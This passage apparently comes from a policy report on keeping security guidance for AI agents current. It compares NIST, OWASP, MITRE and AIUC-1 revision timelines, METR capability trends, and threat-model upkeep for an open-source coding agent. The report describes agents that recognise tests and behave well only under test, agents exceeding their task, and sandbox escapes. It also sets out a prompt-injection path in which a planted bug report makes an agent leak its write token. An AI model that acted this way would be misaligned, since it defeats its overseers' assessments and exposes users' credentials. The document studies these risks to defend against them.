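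A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent oversteps its limits in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate under test would be only 0.2%, and an assessor who ran 300 tests would have a 55% chance of seeing no failures. That result would normally give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, even though the rate in real tasks is 2%. Running more tests of the same kind would only estimate the 0.2% rate more precisely.

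Agents recognising that they are being tested is probably a bigger problem in tests for uninstructed actions than in contests such as Gray Swan's. Competitors who plant instructions try to make them look like ordinary material, and they discard attacks that the agent treats as suspicious. A test for uninstructed actions has no attacker to make the situation convincing, so the assessor has to do it.

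Realistic test materials help, but they can also introduce problems. For their coding scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used copies of real open-source projects and conversations based on genuine sessions with coding tools. They suggest that coding agents may have resisted more attacks because these conversations resembled material from the models' safety training. If so, the low rate of successful attacks on coding agents partly reflects familiarity, and might not hold for a kind of task the models had never practised.

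Assessors can also compare test results with logs from real use, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test. A large difference would be a warning sign, although the comparison misses any failures that nobody notices. The coding agent's maintainers could do this on a small scale by checking whether the agent stays within its task as reliably on real bug reports as it did in trials.

Test recognition weakens the evidence for any claim about what a model will choose to do, such as "the agent ignores planted instructions" or "the agent never exceeds its task". It has little effect on permission tests, because the assessor can use the agent's credentials directly, without involving the model.

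## How guidance is revised and how long it takes

A permission test or an attack contest gives a result for one agent at one time. Guidance has to serve many agents for years, so its publishers need to revise it as agents gain abilities and attackers find new methods. Whether guidance passes the *timely* test depends on how quickly publishers revise it.

### Measuring the delay

The length of a delay depends on which events mark its start and end. The table gives four dates for each of three failures.

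| Failure | First public description | First entry in a major list | First specific control in such a list | First serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | June 2025 (EchoLeak) |
| Malicious or altered agent tools | April 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025 | July 2025 (Amazon Q) |
| Uninstructed actions | June 2016 | December 2025 | December 2025 | July 2025 (Replit) |

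Several of these dates depend on judgement. Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, and OWASP's first list for language-model applications covered it that August. In the list, OWASP advised developers to keep outside content separate from users' prompts and to require a person's approval for privileged actions. EchoLeak, which had no known victims, stands in for the first incident because nobody has clearly identified one.

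The second row covers tools that carry hidden instructions or change after a user has approved them. The security company Invariant Labs described both in April 2025. OWASP's list for agents followed in December. According to Schneider's summary, its measures include pinning each tool by a hash, a short code that changes if the tool's content does. The list also calls for kill switches, which would help with uninstructed actions. The 2016 date in the third row comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed AI systems that game their objectives or cause harmful side effects.

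The next table gives the gaps in months, and adds the joint guidance on agents that six national agencies published in May 2026.

| Failure | From description to list | Specific control | Joint agency guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 6 | 22 before the incident | 11 after the incident |
| Malicious or altered agent tools | 8 | 5 after | 10 after |
| Uninstructed actions | 114 | 5 after | 10 after |

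OWASP had advice on planted instructions almost two years before EchoLeak became public, but the advice was too general to stop it. The delay in guidance on altered tools matters less than it seems, because SP 800-53 already had restrictions on software changes that would have stopped the attack on Amazon Q.

The figure of 114 months is the least reliable. In 2016 few AI systems could do much damage by themselves, so nobody had an urgent reason to write controls for them. OWASP's 2023 list also had an entry on excessive agency, which covered damage from a malfunctioning model. If that entry counts as describing uninstructed actions, the first listing came 23 months before the Replit incident instead of five months after it.

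### The progress of NIST's overlays

NIST's overlays are a good case for studying delay because the agency has published its targets. The US government's fiscal year starts in October, so the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 ran from April to June 2026.

| Date | What NIST did | Plan or status |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | Published a concept paper | Five proposed overlays, two of them for agents |
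| Later in 2025 | Set a first target | A public draft of one overlay early in fiscal year 2026 |
| 8 January 2026 | Published an outline for predictive AI | First drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 |
| 20 October 2026 | Renamed the project | Both agent overlays still only proposed |

NIST originally meant to work through the overlays one at a time, beginning with a draft in the autumn of 2025. In the January outline, NIST moved that target to the spring of 2026 and set out five volumes. The last is the agent volume, which will contain the single-agent and multi-agent overlays. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources". When NIST updated the project page in October, almost four months after the spring target had passed, the page still offered only the outline and the concept paper.

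One reason to put agents last is that predictive AI is better understood. Another is that NIST wants to use what it learns from each volume in the next. An agent overlay written in 2025 might have relied on filters that adaptive attacks have since defeated. But this order means that organisations wait longest for help with the systems that have caused the incidents described here. NIST could shorten the wait by publishing a rough outline for agents now, as it did for predictive AI. Even a table of ten controls with notes would give the maintainers of the open-source library something to start from.

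The overlays also depend on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, because NIST builds them by matching those attacks to controls. In October the project page still named the taxonomy's March 2025 edition as the source, and that edition was the only item in the project's list of publications, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). The newest relevant draft is its successor, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), written with colleagues from universities, industry and Britain's AI Security Institute. It appeared on 9 November, more than 19 months after the previous edition, with a 39-day comment period. If NIST waits for the final version before finishing the agent overlay, any delay to the taxonomy will delay the overlay.

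### Comparing the delay with the growth of capabilities

AI models improved a great deal while NIST worked on the overlays. METR measures this improvement with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

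About 14 months passed between the concept paper and the renaming. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown about 15-fold in that time. If the trend continues and NIST finishes the series at the end of 2027, 28 months after the concept paper, the horizon would have grown roughly 220-fold.

These figures are only illustrative, partly because they depend heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) put it at around seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025, which would make the increase fourfold instead of 15-fold. METR also warned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

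The growth rate is still better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would put the 15-fold figure between about 12 and 20. But the horizons of individual models could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between people. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

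Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't raise difficulty by the same amount each time either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

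Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how quickly guidance goes out of date, because some safeguards depend on capability more than others. A package registry that refuses releases from the coding agent's account will do so whether the agent can handle one-hour or 15-hour tasks. By contrast, a limit on how long an agent may run unsupervised restricts it less once it can do a day's work in that time, and a small mistake in a container's settings becomes more dangerous when the agent is good at finding such mistakes. The comparison is a reason to review these safeguards often, but it doesn't show how many of them have failed.

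### How NIST and other agencies revise guidance

NIST can move quickly when the change is small. In 2025 it added material on software patches to SP 800-53 in response to an executive order. It issued the draft on 22 July, took comments for two weeks and published the final version, Release 5.2.0, on 27 August. Those 36 days don't include the time NIST spent writing the draft.

This point release added three controls or enhancements and revised one more. It did not change the three baselines, so an organisation that follows only its baseline had no new requirements to meet. That keeps audits stable, but if NIST added a control for agents in the same way, it could have just as little effect.

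NIST's process for revising SP 800-53 should suit agents well. According to *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment*, only new or changed controls go out for comment, and anyone can suggest a control or an edit at any time. This gives people a way to report weak requirements, something Stevens and colleagues found lacking in the standards they audited in 2020. Someone who noticed that the input validation control lets planted instructions through could propose new wording without waiting for a comment round.

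A request for information is slower because it comes before any drafting. CAISI opened its request about agents on 8 January 2026 and gave the public 60 days to respond. One question was how controls might need to change as agents become more capable. CAISI published a summary of the responses, NIST AI 800-5, in May, but NIST still had to turn the responses into guidance.

Joint agency publications can respond to events sooner. The October 2026 practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents came a few months after the summer's sandbox escapes. NIST, NSA and CISA labelled the document version 1.0 and wrote that they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. They also left some work for later, including an incident severity scale. An assessor checking an organisation against the practices would have to decide what counts as enough.

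NIST has also begun to publish material on agents in blog posts. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. A post can be published in weeks, but it isn't part of a baseline, so a company can't easily require its suppliers to follow it.

### How OWASP and MITRE revise their lists

OWASP publishes its lists in editions, written largely by volunteers. The second edition of its list for language-model applications came out in November 2024, 15 months after the first, and the separate list for agents followed 13 months later. These intervals are shorter than the one between NIST's taxonomies, but a technique that appears just after an edition can still be missing from the list for more than a year.

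The list for agents, which OWASP labels as its 2026 edition, includes a tracker that matches known exploits and incidents to the ten risks, making it easier to check that an entry describes something real. However, the tracker includes only failures that someone noticed and published, and security researchers publish far more about attacks than about agents that quietly exceed their task. If OWASP ranked risks by the number of recorded cases, it would probably underrate the risk of agents taking actions nobody instructed them to take.

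MITRE updates ATLAS in smaller steps by adding techniques and case studies, some of which come from outside contributors. In October 2025, it added 14 techniques for attacks on agents with the help of the security company Zenity. Small additions are easier in ATLAS than in a top ten, where a new entry has to displace an old one. They also cause less trouble for auditors, because organisations don't certify themselves against ATLAS. But a new technique only describes a threat, and someone still has to write the control for it.

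Several respondents to CAISI wanted better shared records. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for an extension of ATLAS and a public database of AI vulnerabilities, modelled on the CVE system, which gives each known software flaw its own number. Such a database would suit a flaw like EchoLeak, which a supplier can fix, but would be less useful for a weakness that every language model shares, because there would be no patch to record.

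### AIUC-1 and the gaps that OWASP found

AIUC-1, an audited standard for agents, has the fastest regular revision process. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company developed it with more than 250 security leaders and revises it every quarter. According to Schneider, it has about 50 requirements, each with numbered items of evidence that an organisation can show an auditor. A certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter.

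OWASP's May 2026 crosswalk is a table that links its agent risks to AIUC-1 requirements. It marks a link as primary if the requirement addresses the core of the risk, and secondary if it only supports other measures. For example, logging is primary for poisoned memory, which is hard to notice without a record, but secondary for planted instructions, where prevention should come first.

To make the crosswalk, OWASP had to look for an AIUC-1 requirement matching each measure it recommends. It found eight gaps. Four needed new requirements, and the other four needed an existing requirement to cover more. Schneider compared these gaps with the July 2026 release of the standard. In the table, "required" items apply by default, while an organisation can choose whether to include "optional" ones in its audit.

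| Gap found in May | Required in July | Optional in July | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication between agents | Agents prove their identity to each other | Signed messages | Protection against an attacker resending an old message |
| Agent identity and containment | – | A verifiable identity for each agent | Kill switches |
| Supply chain | – | Signed code, checks for altered tool definitions | Version control for prompts |
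| Cascading failures | Limits on the rate and number of tool calls | – | Separation of the part that plans from the part that acts |
| Tool infrastructure | A list of approved tool servers, a log of every call | Records of delegation between agents | Checks that a tool does only what it advertises |
| Monitoring of running agents | Monitoring of agents' actions | Sandboxing, checks before an action runs | – |
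| Excessive use of resources | Quotas for each tool | – | Alerts for abnormal spending |
| Strict formats for inputs and outputs | Checks on the agent's output | Checks on data passing to and from tools | Strict formats between the agent and its model |

By July the standard covered at least part of every gap, probably much sooner than a government catalogue would. Some of that speed comes from making new items optional, which gives organisations time to prepare and does not suddenly make existing certificates look inadequate. However, a certified company may have none of the new safeguards, so a buyer would need to ask which optional items the audit included as well as whether the company passed.

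The optional check for altered tool definitions, for example, would detect a tool whose description changed after approval. But a tool server can change what a tool does without changing its description, and the hash would still match. The new item alone therefore doesn't close the supply-chain gap, and Schneider wants isolation and limits on credentials and network access in addition to the hash check.

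AIUC-1's missing kill switch is harder to excuse, and it shows that frequent revision doesn't guarantee that an omission gets fixed. OWASP had recommended a kill switch in December 2025. AIUC-1 had two quarterly releases between then and July, if it kept to its schedule, but the July release still didn't include one. In October 2026, the three US agencies also told developers to build ways to stop an agent quickly.

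When a standard changes rapidly, documents that refer to it can also go out of date. The crosswalk cites a requirement on approving system changes, E007, which AIUC-1 has since retired. A company that copied the crosswalk into its procedures in May would have been working towards a requirement that no longer existed.

### Ways to keep guidance current

Publishers and organisations can use several designs, alone or combined, to keep guidance up to date. The table compares them on speed, whether audits stay comparable from year to year, the cost to small firms, and the risk that one vendor's architecture becomes the standard.

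| Design | Speed | Audit stability | Cost to small firms | Risk of fixing one architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable principles with a fast-changing annex | Fast for details | Good if audits name a dated annex | Moderate | Highest in the annex |
| Revision after incidents or capability results | Fast once something triggers it | Poor, because dates are unpredictable | High if revisions come in bursts | Moderate |
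| Expiry dates | Prevents neglect but doesn't speed up writing | Good | Moderate, and it recurs | Low |
| Machine-readable controls | Speeds up distribution only | Good | Low if the tools are free | Moderate |
| Shared incident reporting | Speeds up warnings | Little effect | Moderate | Low |
| A duty to redo the threat model after changes | Immediate for changes a team knows about | Moderate | High unless the duty has limits | Low |

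With an annex, a publisher can keep a principle such as least privilege in the main text for decades and update the advice on agents every few months. The October practices work partly like this, since they refer throughout to the more stable Cybersecurity Framework. The main danger is that the annex becomes the real standard without getting the same scrutiny as the main text. Annexes also tend to name specific protocols and products. One of AIUC-1's evidence items, for instance, concerns which MCP servers an agent may reach, so a company whose agents use another protocol has to work out what would be equivalent.

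Revising guidance after an incident ensures that the publisher responds to a real problem, but somebody has to suffer the incident first. Capability results could give an earlier warning. A publisher might promise to review its advice on unsupervised agents whenever METR's time horizon doubles, which at the current rate would mean more than three reviews a year. But individual horizon estimates are so uncertain that one new measurement could easily trigger a review too early or too late. A better trigger would be a result tied to a particular safeguard, such as the first model that regularly escapes from a standard container. Reliability could also be a trigger. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%, so a publisher could keep restricting agents there until they reach that level.

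Expiry dates deal with a different problem, old guidance that nobody has checked. They work well for certificates, because an auditor can repeat the audit, but they are riskier for guidance. If the agent overlay expired after 18 months and its replacement ran as late as the first draft has, organisations would have no valid overlay. It would be safer to leave an overdue document in force and mark it as unreviewed, so that readers know to be careful.

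NIST already offers SP 800-53 in machine-readable formats, including OSCAL, which it provides with each update. A program can compare two versions and list which controls changed, so a small firm doesn't have to reread hundreds of pages. It can also link a control to an automatic test, such as an attempt to publish a release from the agent's account. Machine-readable formats don't help with requirements that nobody can test, and they don't speed up the writing of guidance. NIST plans to release the overlays in such formats only when they are final, so organisations waiting for a draft haven't benefited.

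Shared incident reporting would help every publisher. The October practices already encourage it, and the Agentic Futures Initiative, another respondent to CAISI, proposed using the existing centres through which companies in the same industry exchange warnings. Reports of near-misses would be especially useful because they reveal weaknesses before anyone is harmed. But companies may fear lawsuits or bad publicity, and a small firm may not have the staff to investigate properly. Most firms could still complete a short form covering the most important questions: what the agent could reach, what it had read and what it did.

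The risk of fixing one architecture applies to all these designs. Wallsten and Oh Lam think the market currently offers some protection, because the companies that answered CAISI work on many parts of agent systems and none is dominant enough to define the framework. They are more worried about the standards process, particularly on agent identity, where NIST is now writing its series of posts. Publishers can reduce the risk by stating the result they want. "The registry refuses releases from the agent's account" leaves a team free to choose its technology, whereas a requirement to use a certain kind of digital credential does not. A small team may not know how to achieve the result, so publishers could give two or three worked examples from different suppliers and state that none is compulsory.

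### Working one design through for the coding agent

The duty to redo a threat model is the only one of the six designs that the open-source maintainers could adopt without waiting for anyone else. Suppose they have already moved the publishing secret to a separate release job, and the agent can only propose changes for a person to merge. They would then write down what their threat model assumes and which events would require them to redo it.

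| Subject | Assumption | Event that reopens it | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can post text only in the repository | A new tool, data source or memory | Add the new data flows and look for a path to a credential |
| Permissions | The agent's account can't merge or publish | Any change to the write token or the repository's settings | Try both actions with the agent's account |
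| Model | The container holds the current version | The provider offers a new version | Repeat the attacks and the tests of the container |
| Known attacks | No published attack has an open path | A new OWASP edition or an incident with a similar agent | Compare the attack with the attack tree |

A few months later, a maintainer wants the agent to announce its fixes in the project's public chat. The new tool reopens the first assumption, and they work through the change:

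1. They add two data flows to their table. Messages go from the container to the chat, and replies from strangers go from the chat to the prompt.
2. They look for new paths. A planted bug report could tell the agent to post the write token in the chat, where anyone could copy it. The publishing secret is out of reach, so this is less serious than it would once have been, but a stranger with the token could still propose changes in the agent's name.
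3. They choose a safeguard outside the model. The agent no longer writes the message. A conventional program posts a fixed sentence with the number of the bug and a link to the proposed fix, and it doesn't pass replies back to the agent.
4. They test the safeguard by trying to post other text from the agent's container, and confirm that the attempt fails.
5. They record the change, the path they found and the result of the test, and then switch the tool on.

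The fixed sentence makes the announcements less informative, which seems a reasonable trade-off. The review also took the maintainers very little work, because they looked only at what had changed.

Few volunteer projects could spare the time for a full session after every change. As an invented example, suppose the agent's tools change 12 times a year, its permissions four times and its model six times. A two-hour session with three people for each of the 22 changes would take 132 person-hours. If one person instead spends half an hour on each change and calls a full session only for the four most serious, the total falls to 35 person-hours. The permission tests can run automatically after every change. The person doing the short check may miss a serious change, so the maintainers should decide in advance which changes, such as any new way to send data out, always require a full session.

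An assessor could audit this without repeating the analysis by sampling changes from the project's history, checking that each has an entry dated before it took effect, and repeating a few of the tests. Two teams might still reach different conclusions about the same change, so the audit would show that a team had reviewed its agent, but only the tests would show that a safeguard works.

Control CM-04 in SP 800-53 could already cover this duty. It requires an organisation to analyse the security effects of a change before making it, and NIST included it in its sample overlay for predictive AI. But if the provider replaces the model, nobody in the project has made a change to analyse. The maintainers can ask for a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and otherwise repeat the tests on a schedule. NIST could close this loophole by adding one sentence to the agent overlay stating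 that a new model version counts as a change to the system, whoever makes it.
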